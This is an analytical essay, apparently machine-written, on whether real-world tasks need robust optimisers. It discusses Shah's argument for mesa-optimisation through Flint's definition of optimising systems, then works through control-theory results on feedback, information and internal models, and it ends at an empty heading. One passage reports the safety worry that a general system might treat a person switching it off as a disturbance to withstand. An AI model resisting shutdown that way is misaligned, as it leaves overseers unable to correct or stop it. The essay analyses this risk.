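# Whether real-world tasks require robust optimisers, and what follows for how general AI is made

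## The claim and the definitions it rests on

In AI safety research, mesa-optimisation is when a search process, such as the training of a neural network, produces a system that is itself an optimiser. To make a modern AI system, engineers write a training algorithm rather than the system's behaviour itself. The algorithm automatically adjusts a network's numerical settings (its weights) until the network's outputs score well on some measure. The result is often a policy, a rule that maps whatever the system observes to what it does next. In reinforcement learning, the system acts in an environment and collects a numerical reward, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards the actions that earned more. People choose the measure and the reward but don't directly choose what the finished policy steers towards, so safety researchers care whether training will produce policies that steer towards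 anything at all.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, made a short argument about this in a comment on Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place. He argued that because the world is complex and noisy, most economically useful work needs something that keeps steering towards its goal. He also argued that people will probably find it easier to write algorithms that find a general AI (one that can do at least as wide a range of tasks as humans, at least as well) than to write one themselves. Both claims seem almost obvious, but how much they prove depends on what counts as an optimiser. Shah used the definition in Flint's essay, which writers on the forum were still citing in May 2026.

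### Systems that recover

Flint wanted a single definition to cover both a computer program solving an optimisation problem and a team of people building a house. He defined an optimising system as a physical system that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a much larger set, called the basin of attraction, and that keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. A disturbance (Flint writes "perturbation") is any influence on the outcome that the actor did not choose and could not fully predict. The system includes everything involved, the worker as well as the material.

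His smallest example is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts from a guess, x = 1, and tries to make the quantity (x² − 2)² as small as possible. On every pass it works out the slope of that quantity, 4x(x² − 2), and moves x a small step downhill:

x ← x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2)

At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004, and the guesses rise slowly towards 1.41421. Suppose someone opens a debugger halfway through and overwrites x with 3. The slope there is 84, the next guess is 2.916, and the guesses fall back to the same answer. Very little software recovers like this. If someone overwrote a central variable in a web server while it was handling a request, the server would probably crash or return nonsense.

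Flint overestimates the size of the basin, counting every number the computer can represent as a starting point from which the program succeeds. With the step size in his code, arithmetic shows that almost all positive values below about 15.9 lead to the right answer (the exceptions bring x so close to zero that the program stops), but many other values do not. If x is overwritten with 0, the slope is zero, so the program halts and reports 0. If x is overwritten with 20, the program settles on minus the square root of two. With 30, each step overshoots by more than the last until the numbers overflow. These failures don't undermine the definition, because Flint insists that every basin has an outer edge, but they show how easy it is to overestimate robustness, even in eight lines of code.

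The house is the more intuitive case. If builders are sealed in a chamber with food, lighting, materials, a blueprint and a reason to follow it, the contents of the chamber tend to turn into a house that matches the blueprint. If an intruder knocks down some of the walls at night and moves the materials, the builders will find the materials in the morning and rebuild the walls. Here too, recovery has a limit. If the intruder scrambles the chamber so badly that it no longer holds living builders or usable materials, no house appears.

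Most physical systems do not recover in this way. Moving one ball a few inches on a table of rolling billiard balls will probably change where they all come to rest. The effect of nudging a satellite does not grow, but it does not fade either, and the satellite stays in a slightly different orbit. One reader replied that whether a satellite counts as an optimising system depends on where one draws the system's boundary and which target one has in mind. Many satellites carry thrusters that push them back to their chosen orbit, and a satellite together with its thrusters is an optimising system. That seems right, and it is close to the idea Shah took up, in which adding one object to an environment changes whether the whole recovers.

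Flint describes optimising systems by three measures:

- Robustness: along how many dimensions can one disturb the system, and how hard, before it stops heading for its target?
- Duality: how far can one split the system into a part that does the optimising and a part that undergoes it?
- Retargetability: can a microscopic change produce a system that is just as robust but heads for a different target?

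A robot that moves a vase is high on duality, because the robot is separate from the vase. It is also easy to retarget, since changing a few memory registers will make it move the vase somewhere else. A tree has no separate part that does the optimising. It will sprout again after someone cuts it off at the trunk, but making it grow leaves of another shape would require altering the genes in all its cells at once. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley will still get there after a shove, but a fence across the slope stops it. A capable robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom would lift it over the fence. Flint concludes that optimisation comes in degrees, with the bare ball near the weak end. He also points out that adding the robot brings new weaknesses. One flipped bit in the wrong place can disable it, and a flipped sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the highest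 point instead of the lowest.

These measures have no units. A reader noted that you can make any system's basin look as large as you like by adding dummy variables to its description that reset to zero at every step. So claims that one system is more robust than another are safest when one withstands everything the other does and more, as with the ball and the robot.

### Shah's argument in Flint's terms

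Shah used this vocabulary to define what it means for an AI system to be good at something.

- A task is an environment together with a set of target configurations. He restricts it to "interesting" tasks such as building a chair, and leaves out such things as getting air molecules into one particular arrangement.
- An object solves a task if adding it to the environment turns the whole into an optimising system for those targets.
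- The object's performance is how quickly the system then gets to a target and how well it withstands disturbances.
- Its generality depends on how many tasks it can solve, how varied they are, and how well it performs on them.

A general AI is a program at least as general as humans. A robust optimiser is anything that turns its environment into an optimising system that withstands disturbances of many kinds and sizes.

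Flint liked the account of generality but saw a gap in it. Someone has to tell the vase robot where to put the vase, and a robot with different coordinates in its memory is, strictly speaking, a different object. He suggested thinking of a function that takes a goal and returns the object to place in the environment. Shah had imagined that each task would come with its own specification, but he agreed that one could also ask what the object would do if given a different goal. He added that this would separate ability from willingness. Shah wrote that he could lock puppies in cages but wouldn't, and that anyone who looked only at his behaviour would conclude that he couldn't.

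Shah pointed out another problem with his definition. It implies that accounting software alone solves the task of producing correct accounts, because the software and an accountant together form an optimising system for that task. By the same reasoning, a human liver solves the task of making money, because adding a liver to a world that contains a worker who lacks one creates a system that tends towards a fuller bank account. Flint had used the liver to argue that we should not always expect to find the part of a system that does the optimising. A person without a liver earns no money, but it would be odd to call the liver a money-making device. Shah tentatively suggested requiring robustness to changes in what the humans do. That would exclude both cases, since neither the software nor the liver can make up for a person who stops trying. But it would also exclude many useful AI products,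 because they rely on a person to notice when something has gone wrong.

With the definitions in place, Shah's passage comes down to three premises.

1. Most economically useful tasks need a robust optimiser. The world is too complex and noisy for direct set-up, which means bringing about the target by a fixed sequence of actions chosen in advance, with no later correction.
2. A general AI is something that can supply a robust optimiser for a great many of these tasks.
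3. People will find it easier to write an algorithm that finds such an AI than to write the AI itself.

The premise about useful tasks is a claim about the world that people can check. Engineers would put the contrast in terms of feedback. An open-loop process, such as a toaster on a timer, takes no measurements during the task. A closed-loop process, such as an oven with a thermostat, takes measurements and acts on them. A car without sensors would run in open loop and probably could not do its job. But the engineers' distinction does not quite match Shah's. The ball in the valley measures nothing, yet it returns to the bottom after a shove because gravity pulls it back. Some jobs may therefore be robust without a controller, if someone arranges the physics well at the start.

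The premise about what a general AI supplies is close to true by definition, but the word "supply" is ambiguous. Shah writes of general AIs that can "create" robust optimising systems, which leaves open whether the AI does the steering itself or installs a system, such as a thermostat, that then works without it.

The remaining premise is a forecast about engineers, and Shah offers it as no more than likely. It is also independent of the others. Someone could agree that useful work needs robust optimisers, and that a general AI would supply them, and still expect programmers to write that AI by hand. Equally, search might turn out to be the easiest way to make capable software even if most jobs needed nothing but direct set-up. Shah needs the claim about tasks in order to say that the product will be an optimiser, and the claim about engineers in order to say that search will find it. Only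 the two together give mesa-optimisation. (He also gave a companion argument for deep learning in particular, from the large amount of data it would need to learn each task separately.)

Two possible optimising systems are involved, one after the other. The first is neural-network training, which works like the square-root program with x replaced by billions of weights and (x² − 2)² by a measure of the network's errors. Shah used this example when he summarised the essay for his newsletter. The target of this outer search, also called the base optimiser, is a set of weights that produces few errors. The second is the finished network at work in the world, with a target such as an assembled chair. The training run is indisputably an optimising system, but the network it produces need not be one. Flint's own example of an AI system that falls outside his definition is a network that identifies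 faces in images, and such networks are usually made by training.

Shah also explained why the answer matters for safety. As AI systems become more general, people will apply them to more tasks, and the systems will withstand more kinds of disturbance. A person trying to switch the system off is one such disturbance, so if the system's target is not quite what people wanted, the robustness that made it useful could also keep them from stopping it.

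### Two meanings of "optimiser"

Shah called his passage an argument for mesa-optimisation, but Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who coined the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), meant something narrower. They count a system as an optimiser only if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented within the system. A mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser, is a trained system that does this when it runs. Flint's definition concerns only the behaviour of the whole system, and he advises people to stop asking which part is the optimiser.

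The essay *Selection vs Control* had already commented on the gap between the two. It divides optimisers into two clusters, selection and control. Selection roughly means trying many candidates and keeping the best, while a controller acts on the one world it is in and cannot undo its actions. The mesa-optimisation paper covered selection and explicitly excluded control, a choice the essay calls not obviously right.

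A system can meet one of the two definitions without meeting the other. A thermostat and a heater will bring a room back to 20 degrees from a wide range of temperatures, though the thermostat never compares options. A trained policy might likewise bring a disturbed system back on course using only heuristics, which are fixed learned rules that map situations to actions. Conversely, a program may search through a million chess moves, print the best one and stop. It has searched internally, but it hasn't brought checkmate any closer in an actual game unless somebody plays the move.

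A commenter asked Shah whether a hypothetical system contradicted his claim that deep learning would get to general AI by creating a new optimiser. In the example, engineers train a giant model to predict a huge quantity of real-world data. They then build a separate, possibly hand-written interface that takes a task description and consults the model about what to do. Together, the two could perform as well as a human across a very wide range of tasks, so the combination would be a general AI by Shah's definition. But neither part is an optimising AI by itself, and the arrangement does not look much like mesa-optimisation.

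Shah answered that he meant the whole system. He agreed that it does not fit the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and said he does not like that definition. He usually uses "mesa-optimisation" to mean that running the model's parameters "instantiates a computation that does 'reasoning'", and he thought the hypothetical system qualified.

This removes the contradiction but requires a weaker reading of the third premise. If the interface is hand-written, people have written part of the general AI and found the rest by search, so the premise can mean only that search finds most of the competence, not necessarily the finished optimiser. The example is no longer unusual, since companies now build AI agents by wrapping ordinary software around a trained language model. Shah put "reasoning" in quotation marks and did not define it. It is a stricter criterion than Flint's definition,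 which a thermostat meets without reasoning, but a looser one than internal search.

If the premises are true, they support the conclusion that general AI will be an optimiser in Flint's sense. Concluding that it will also reason or search internally requires a further argument about what a system must contain to behave robustly. Shah regarded the argument's looseness as a virtue. On his reading, it implies that some general inner optimiser will exist but doesn't establish much about what it will optimise for, and people might be able to retarget it by giving it instructions. Citing the passage as evidence that trained systems will have fixed goals of their own therefore goes beyond what Shah claimed.

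### Learning and time

AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy reviewed Flint's essay, and her review won a prize in LessWrong's retrospective *2020 Review*. She found the definition sound but not new, because it describes what mathematicians call an attractor. She also found the clause about disturbances redundant, because a disturbance that leaves the system inside its basin cannot change where the system is heading.

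Her main complaint was that learning had been omitted, since she defined agency as optimisation plus learning. An agent can steer a class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in, and theories of reinforcement learning take this for granted. If learning is left out, a worry about "optimisation risk" has to include pandemics, because bacteria optimise for infection, and runaway global warming, although these call for quite different remedies. She also remarked that Flint, who places optimising systems between AI systems in general and goal-directed agents, illustrates this middle category with a tree and never with an AI.

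Flint had already conceded part of this in the original thread. A reader asked whether a large black hole turns its galaxy into a system that optimises for a large black hole. Flint said yes, admitted that his definition was therefore not yet a good account of agency, and pointed to Shah's comment as a promising route to one. Shah's notion of generality provides part of what Kosoy wanted. A task includes its environment, so an object that solves many varied tasks must cope with many environments, which a black hole does not do. But Shah's notion doesn't require the object to find out where it is. An impossibly large table of ready-made responses, one for every situation in every environment, would count as fully general without learning anything.

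This weakens the step to general AI, but not the claim that useful tasks need robust optimisers, since many useful devices correct errors without learning anything. Nobody can write the table, and a system that must handle environments its makers did not foresee will in practice have to learn about them as it goes. Shah's definitions neither mention such learning nor rule it out.

A commenter, most likely the researcher John Wentworth, raised the other objection, that Flint's definition requires a process with a beginning and an end, whereas some optimisation has no such process. To make (x − 3)² as small as possible, one can improve a guess step by step, as the square-root program does, or set the slope, 2(x − 3), to zero and solve to get x = 3. The algebra gives the best answer directly, with no series of improving guesses for anyone to disturb, and it would be strange to say that it does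 not optimise.

Flint asked why needing time should count against a definition. The reply was that the usual mathematical statement of an optimisation problem doesn't include time, so it would be surprising if the concept needed it. Someone later proposed treating the computer's starting state as the starting point and the program's run as the path. The objection was that Flint's targets have to be a subset of the states the system starts from, and a one-shot program's starting state may not overlap with its possible answers.

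The objector added that AI systems could mix the two methods. Standard algorithms for finding the eigenvalues of a matrix break the problem into smaller ones and solve those by repeated improvement, but the procedure that combines the pieces does not iterate. Much reasoning may work this way. If so, an AI could contain many small optimisers in Flint's sense, each with a different target from the AI as a whole, and making each optimiser safe would not make the AI safe.

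The objection seems correct about the word "optimisation", and Flint's definition is better read as defining one important kind. The objection also matters for Shah's argument in a different way. Another commenter observed that a one-shot optimiser relies completely on its internal model, because it never tries anything out. That makes it the computational counterpart of direct set-up, where one works out the answer and carries it out without revisiting it. This is safe for (x − 3)², because the formula is itself the problem. But a builder's plan always differs somewhat from the site, and whether direct set-up is good enough there depends on how large the difference is and whether it grows during the work.

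## When noise makes feedback necessary

In 2019, the year before his comment on Flint's essay, Shah asked readers to imagine programming a self-driving car to travel from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. He granted that, in principle, someone could compute the whole drive in advance if they could predict the weather, the friction on every stretch of road, the movements of all other cars and the exact effect of every touch of the pedals. But real predictions always contain some error, and Shah argued that the errors compound as the plan runs. He doubted that even powerful AI systems would ever manage the drive without sensors. Sensors make the job far easier, because the controller only has to keep the car heading roughly the right way and correct its mistakes as they appear.

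He is surely right about the car. A heading error of a tenth of a degree carries a car two metres sideways in a little over a kilometre, and the route is roughly 600 kilometres long. But Shah's later claim was about most useful tasks, and errors do not compound in all of them. In some they only add up, and in others they fade without correction.

### What becomes of an error

One equation is enough to show what the answer depends on:

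x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here x is the distance from a target at 0, u is the push that the actor chooses at each step, and w is a random disturbance. The disturbances average zero, have a standard deviation of 0.1 and are independent from one step to the next. The number a, which depends on the task, is the factor by which an error grows or shrinks in one step if nobody acts. The system starts at x = 0.

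An actor without sensors must fix every push in advance. The disturbances average out to zero, so the best fixed plan is to leave the system alone. After one step, x is simply the first disturbance. After two steps it is a times the first disturbance plus the second. In general, a disturbance from k steps ago counts aᵏ times. The variances of independent disturbances add, so after T steps:

variance of x = 0.01 · (1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2(T−1)))

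With a = 0.5 the terms shrink so quickly that the sum never exceeds 4/3, and the typical error (the standard deviation) settles at about 0.115. With a = 1 every term is 1, so the sum reaches 100 after 100 steps, and the typical error is 1.0. With a = 1.1 the sum reaches about 900 million after 100 steps, and the typical error is about 3,000.

Now suppose the actor can measure x perfectly. Setting u(t) = −a·x(t) cancels everything left over from the past, so only the newest disturbance remains. The typical error is then 0.1 for every value of a. With the same noise in each case, feedback reduces the error by about an eighth when a = 0.5, by a factor of 10 when a = 1, and by a factor of 30,000 when a = 1.1.

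So direct set-up can work despite noise, depending on whether the task damps, keeps or amplifies errors, how long the task lasts, and how large an error people will accept. If they accept a typical error of 1, a blind plan lasts 100 steps when a = 1 and 16 steps when a = 1.1. If they accept a typical error of 10, it lasts 10,000 steps when a = 1, but only 40 when a = 1.1.

Making w ten times smaller also makes x ten times smaller, so better prediction has the same effect as a wider tolerance. When a = 1.1, a forecaster ten times as accurate gains only 24 more steps. This supports Shah's doubt about powerful AI systems, at least for tasks that amplify errors.

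The car falls between these last two cases. Small steering errors add up to errors in heading, which add up to sideways drift. The drift grows as time to the power 1.5, which is faster than when a = 1 but far slower than when a = 1.1. Lanes are narrow enough that this growth still makes feedback necessary.

### Tasks that correct themselves

Engineers call a system passively stable if it returns to its resting point without measuring anything, as Flint's ball does in its valley. In the equation this means that a lies between −1 and 1. People often build such systems. A funnel brings grain to one spot from wherever it lands, a mould gives plaster its shape, and a keel rights a boat after a gust. The keel's designer had to understand the disturbances, but the keel works without information about any particular gust.

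A fixed action can even determine the target. With a = 0.5, a constant push of 5 makes x settle around 10 from any starting point. This system is an optimising system by Flint's definition, and direct set-up is enough to create it.

Damping deals well with passing disturbances but not with a lasting mistake about how the system works. Suppose the true value of a is 0.55 but the designer believes it is 0.5. The same push of 5 then brings x to 11.1 and keeps it there. A controller designed with the same wrong value but given a perfect sensor, using u = 10 − 0.5x, brings x to about 10.5, so feedback removes about half of the error. Removing the rest requires a controller that also keeps a running total of its errors, which is an instance of the internal model principle in control theory.

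### Poor sensors and expensive ones

Real sensors also have errors. Suppose the sensor's typical error is 0.2 and the actor treats every reading as the truth. The actor still cancels the old error, but it adds the sensor's error multiplied by a, so the variance of x becomes 0.01 + 0.04a². When a = 0.5, the typical error is 0.141, which is worse than the 0.115 from doing nothing. When a = 1, it is 0.224, far better than the 1.0 from doing nothing.

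The naive controller does badly when a = 0.5 because it corrects for sensor noise as if it were real displacement. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (Bania, 2019) derives the best correction for a single step. If the system's position has variance s and the sensor's error has variance r, the best correction is a fraction s/(s + r) of the reading. This leaves a variance of s·r/(s + r), which is always smaller than s, the variance without any correction. For example, suppose x is typically 0.1 from the target and the sensor is typically off by 0.2. Correcting by the full reading leaves a typical error of 0.2, while correcting by a fifth of the reading reduces it to about 0.09.

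The same reasoning applies when the process runs for many steps. The best controller in the long run acts on about 24% of each reading when a = 0.5, 39% when a = 1 and 44% when a = 1.1. It trusts the sensor more when the task amplifies errors, because x is then less certain before each reading. These are the typical errors for each arrangement:

| a | No feedback, after 100 steps | Perfect sensor | Poor sensor, naive use | Poor sensor, best weighting |
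|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.115 | 0.1 | 0.141 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.160 |
| 1.1 | about 3,000 | 0.1 | 0.242 | 0.177 |

A controller that weights its measurements optimally is never worse than one with no measurements, because it can give them a weight of zero. *The Value of Information and Control*, a section of an AI textbook, makes the same point about decisions in general: information can't lower a decision's expected value, because the person deciding can ignore it. In its example, a person uses an imperfect forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella. Knowing the weather for certain would raise the expected value of the decision from 77 to 91.

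That guarantee assumes the designer knows how accurate the sensor is. Suppose the designer believes the sensor is off by 0.05 when it is actually off by 0.2. With a = 0.5, the controller will then act on about 81% of each reading, and the typical error will be 0.129, which is larger than it would be without the sensor.

The guarantee also assumes that measuring uses no resources. If it does, a controller can measure occasionally and act without feedback in between. To keep the typical error below 0.5 with a perfect sensor, one measurement every 25 steps is enough when a = 1, and one every nine when a = 1.1. When a = 0.5, no measurements are necessary. *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Open-loop and Closed-loop Control* describes an algorithm that learns to mix steps with and without measurement. Between measurements, the controller is uncertain of the system's state, so the algorithm relies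 on a short-term memory of recent observations and actions.

### An opponent who knows the plan

Random disturbances partly cancel one another, but Shah made a stronger claim about adversarial ones. Feedback controllers, especially for motion tasks, can be guaranteed to reach the goal safely against any forces up to a certain size. He wrote that without sensors, such a guarantee is impossible in most environments, because some force can typically make any given plan fail.

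The equation shows why. Let an opponent choose each w, up to 0.1 in either direction. By step 100, the plan's own pushes would have brought x to some point c. If c is zero or positive, the opponent pushes by +0.1 at every step, and if c is negative, by −0.1. Either way, x ends up at least this far from the target:

0.1 · (1 + a + a² + … + a⁹⁹)

That comes to 0.2 when a = 0.5, 10 when a = 1 and about 13,780 when a = 1.1. The opponent can defeat any plan at least half the time without seeing it, by tossing a coin once to choose a direction and then pushing that way throughout. Choosing the plan at random does not help, because the same argument applies to whichever plan is chosen.

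With a perfect sensor, the error never exceeds 0.1. A poor sensor also limits the error well. If a = 1.1 and the sensor's readings are never off by more than 0.2, treating them as exact keeps the error within 0.32.

When a is 1 or more, the opponent can therefore defeat every fixed plan, given enough time. When a = 0.5 and people can tolerate an error of 0.2, no opponent can defeat the plan of doing nothing. Shah's claim includes the word "typically", so it allows for such cases. Any disturbance that keeps pushing in one direction, such as a steady crosswind that nobody forecast, has the same effect as an opponent. For tasks of this kind, the figure of 1.0 for random noise when a = 1 is too optimistic.

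### How much information control takes

Information theory can measure, in bits, how much feedback a task needs. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A system's entropy, the uncertainty about its state, is roughly the number of such questions one would have to ask to find out that state.

A switch is equally likely to be on or off, and an actor who wants it off can only flip it or leave it alone. Flipping it without looking achieves nothing, since the odds remain even. One look provides one bit of information and lets the actor make sure the switch is off. If the look is wrong a tenth of the time, it provides only 0.53 bits, and the switch ends up on a tenth of the time.

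This is the simplest example of a bound that Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved in 2000:

uncertainty removed with feedback ≤ most that a blind action can remove + information measured

Each bit that a controller measures therefore removes at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what blind action could remove. The blind term covers passive stability. If the actor had a button that turned the switch off whatever its current position, it would not need to look. Touchette and Lloyd clarified in a longer treatment, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, that this term must be the largest blind reduction possible across all starting distributions, because a measurement changes the distribution that the action then works on.

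Touchette and Lloyd also tested the theory in simulations of the logistic map, x → r·x·(1 − x), a formula whose values vary chaotically for many settings of r. The controller adjusted r slightly whenever x came near a chosen point. In one run, it held x close to 0.7355 from step 50 to step 150, and the chaos returned as soon as the controller was switched off. At that setting, each step stretches small differences by a factor of about 1.5 on average, so the theory predicts that x will vary over a range at least 1.5 times as wide as the sensor's resolution. They simulated about 10,000 trajectories for each of four target points, and the ranges were slightly above the predicted minimum. When they gave the sensor random errors instead of a coarse scale, the controller performed well below the optimum.

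The bound concerns only uncertainty about x, which a controller could remove entirely by driving x reliably to the wrong place. Bania extended the idea to other measures of performance and showed that a controller can beat the best blind plan only if its actions carry some information about the system. In his one-step example with random errors, each bit of information can at best halve the typical error. He also called the multi-step version of Touchette and Lloyd's bound "very weak", because it holds for some strategies but may fail for others.

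Another of Bania's examples has no noise. The system starts at 1, the actor has two pushes to bring it to 0, and the actor doesn't know whether a push to the left moves it left or right. If both are equally likely, the best plan without a sensor leaves the system at 1. With a perfect sensor, the actor can make any first push, see which way the system moves, and reach 0 exactly with the second. This resembles Kosoy's point about learning, since the actor succeeds by finding out which of two worlds it is in. It also shows that ignorance can make feedback necessary even without noise.

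For control over many steps, the standard result is the data-rate theorem. It gives the lowest rate of feedback that will stabilise a given system, the problem Nair, Evans and colleagues pose in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*. For the equation here, with a greater than 1, that rate is log₂ a bits per step. Each step stretches the range in which x might lie by a factor of a, and a message of R bits can narrow the range by a factor of at most 2^R. The range stays bounded only if the narrowing keeps up with the stretching. When a = 1.1, this takes about 0.14 bits per step, or roughly one yes-or-no answer every seven steps.

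Most real tasks have more than one variable. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, give the general formula, which they credit to Nair and Evans. It adds up log₂ of the growth factor for every independent direction in which errors grow. Directions in which errors fade add nothing. So a task may have hundreds of variables and need very little feedback, though a single direction in which errors grow is enough to ruin a plan carried out without feedback. For nonlinear systems, according to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), the same formula works for holding a system at a point, but keeping it within a region and bringing it back from anywhere are fundamentally different problems.

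The minimum rate is enough for stability, but control may still be very poor. Suppose that a = 1.1, disturbances reach up to 0.1, and the controller learns every seven steps which side of the target x is on. Errors stay bounded, but the bound is 37. Unreliable messages make control worse. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that over many noisy channels, large errors remain fairly likely however well engineers design the controller. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes a similar limit in living cells, where the number of signalling events restricts how well a cell can control fluctuations in its molecules.

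### A switch with two settings

Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, studied the same equation for *a* ≥ 1 and asked how few bits of feedback are enough to stabilise it. Their simplest controller receives one bit per step, indicating which side of the target *x* is on, and pushes *x* back towards the target.

Suppose again that a = 1.1 and disturbances are at most 0.1, and that x starts within 0.222 of the target. If x is positive, it lies between 0 and 0.222. The next step stretches that range to between 0 and 0.244, and a push of 0.122 in the other direction centres it on the target, between −0.122 and 0.122. The disturbance then moves x by at most 0.1, so x is still within 0.222 of the target. It therefore stays within 0.222 for as long as the device runs, even against an opponent who could make any blind plan miss by 13,780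 in a hundred steps. In general, for disturbances of up to B and any a below 2, the limit is B/(1 − a/2).

This device has two settings and no memory. Like a thermostat, it doesn't compare options, yet the system it steers withstands every disturbance up to the size the designer planned for. The system's basin of attraction is small, though. If something knocks x more than about 1.22 from the target, the push is too weak to bring it back, and x keeps moving away even without another disturbance.

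A single very large disturbance would therefore make it fail, and many kinds of noise occasionally produce one. Kostina and colleagues designed a controller that recovers from such disturbances and still needs only one bit per step when a is below 2. Most of the time it works like the switch. At scheduled times, the bit instead indicates whether x is still within the expected range. If not, the controller stops pushing and checks larger and larger ranges until it locates x, then returns to normal operation. As long as huge disturbances are rare enough, the average size of the error stays bounded.

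The car example shows that some useful tasks need feedback, and the equation shows that in these tasks errors persist or grow until they exceed what people will accept. But the feedback can be very simple. A switch can be enough when the disturbances are small. Recovering from rare large ones takes some memory and an emergency routine, which are still much simpler than reasoning about what to do.

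## What a robust controller must contain

The one-bit switch keeps x within 0.222 of its target, but x never settles at it. That is good enough for many jobs, and the designer needs to know only how fast errors grow and how large the disturbances can be. So a controller can withstand disturbances without containing a model of what causes them. Stricter demands do require such a model, and how much it must cover depends on the demand.

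### A running sum

Suppose that errors fade by a tenth at each step while a steady disturbance adds 1. If nobody acts, x settles at 10. A proportional controller pushes back by a fixed fraction of the current error, here 0.4:

x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) − 0.4·x(t) + 1

Now x settles at 2, the value that equals half of itself plus 1. The error can't stay at 0, because the controller would stop pushing and the disturbance would move x away again. Pushing harder reduces the error. If k replaces 0.4, the error settles at 1/(0.1 + k), but from k = 1.9 upwards the controller overcorrects so much that x never settles. This type of controller therefore can't make the error settle at 0.5 or below.

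The remedy is to add up all past errors and also push back by a tenth of the sum. Starting from 0, x climbs to 1.65 after three steps, falls to 0.23 after ten, and then dies away. The sum settles at 10, so a tenth of it exactly cancels the disturbance. This works without the controller being given the size of the disturbance, and even if the designer's other numbers are somewhat wrong. For example, if errors actually fade by a fifth at each step, x still ends at 0. Engineers call such a sum an integrator, and it is the "I" in the widely used PID controller.

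The sum is the simplest case of the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham proved for linear systems in the 1970s. *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2021) explains that the principle concerns controllers that drive the error to zero and keep doing so when the properties of the controlled system vary. Such a controller must measure the quantity it regulates, and its feedback path must include a copy of the process that generates the disturbances. A constant disturbance follows the rule "the next value equals the present one". Once x is at 0, nothing more is added to the sum, so it follows the same rule.

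A disturbance that grows by 0.05 at every step follows a different rule, and one sum is no longer enough. To match the disturbance, a tenth of the sum has to rise by 0.05 per step, but the sum rises only while there are errors, so x settles at 0.5. A second sum, which adds up the values of the first and has a gain of 0.01, removes this error because it can keep growing with the disturbance while x stays at 0.

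Neither controller can cope with a disturbance that alternates between +1 and −1. These are the sizes of the errors that remain in the long run:

| Disturbance | No controller | Proportional | With one sum | With two sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Growing by 0.05 a step | grows without limit | grows without limit | 0.5 | 0 |
| Alternating +1 and −1 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

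All three controllers do worse than no controller against the alternating disturbance, because each correction for the last error pushes in the same direction as the next disturbance. A total whose sign flips at every step would cancel the disturbance, because it also alternates by itself. Independent random noise has no pattern to copy, so some error always remains.

Extra parts also make a controller harder to keep stable. If the gain on the second sum is 0.05 instead of 0.01, x swings more and more widely.

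The internal model principle holds only under further conditions. Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, calls it a "mold" for many possible theorems. A system whose output stays at zero whatever happens outside, such as a perfectly insulated box whose temperature never changes, withstands every disturbance without containing a model of any. Francis and Wonham excluded such cases by requiring the controller to keep working when the controlled system changes. Sontag instead required that sudden changes in the disturbance show up in the output.

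The word "model" may also suggest more than the mathematics contains. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) define a model as a map from the states of one system onto the states of a simpler one. The map must give the same result whether one applies it before or after time passes. In the example with one sum, the map multiplies the disturbance by 10. They show that one can interpret a controller with such a model as a very limited Bayesian reasoner, whose expectations change with time but never in response to an observation. This fits the running sum, because the readings contain no new information once the error is zero.

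### Running totals in bacteria

The bacterium *E. coli* swims towards food by sensing whether the concentration of an attractant is rising or falling. For this to work at any overall concentration, its receptors have to reset. When the concentration jumps and then stays constant, their activity changes briefly and returns to its old value, which biologists call perfect adaptation. According to *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level*, Yi and colleagues showed in 2000 that integral feedback, the chemical equivalent of the running sum, causes this adaptation.

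A cell can build an integrator if its output speeds up the production of some molecule while enzymes remove that molecule at a fixed rate, however much of it there is. If the output is y, the amount of the molecule changes at a rate k·y − c. It stops changing only when y = c/k, which doesn't depend on the outside concentration.

Sontag finds the integrator in a published model of *E. coli* by adding two equations, one for the free receptors and one for the receptors bound to attractant. Binding moves a receptor from the first group to the second, so the outside concentration cancels out of the sum. The total number of receptors then changes at a rate equal to the shortfall in activity. In the living cell, according to *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli*, the integrator is the process that adds methyl groups to the receptors and removes them. The adaptation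 is robust because it depends only on this part of the signalling pathway.

Cells can also adapt without an obvious feedback loop. *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination* gives the example of the incoherent feed-forward loop, in which a signal raises the output directly and also raises a second molecule that lowers it. In the simplest version, with signal u, second molecule z and output y:

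rate of change of z = u − z

rate of change of y = u − z − y

For any constant signal, z rises to u and y returns to 0. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that z − y changes at a rate of y, so the difference between the two molecules' levels is a running total of the output, although neither molecule stores that total alone. A system can therefore contain an internal model in the theorem's sense even if no single part of it is recognisable as one.

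But this loop is fragile. If z lowers the output at only nine-tenths of the assumed strength, y settles at a tenth of the signal instead of 0. Integral feedback doesn't need such exact matching.

Perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in cells, according to *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation*, and near-perfect adaptation may serve them well enough. An imperfect controller also does well in the numerical example. If the sum leaks 1% of its value at every step, it no longer copies the constant disturbance exactly, but the error is only about 0.095, compared with 2 without the sum. The principle sets a strict requirement for zero error but a much looser one for small error, and most useful work only needs the error to be small.

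### The good regulator theorem

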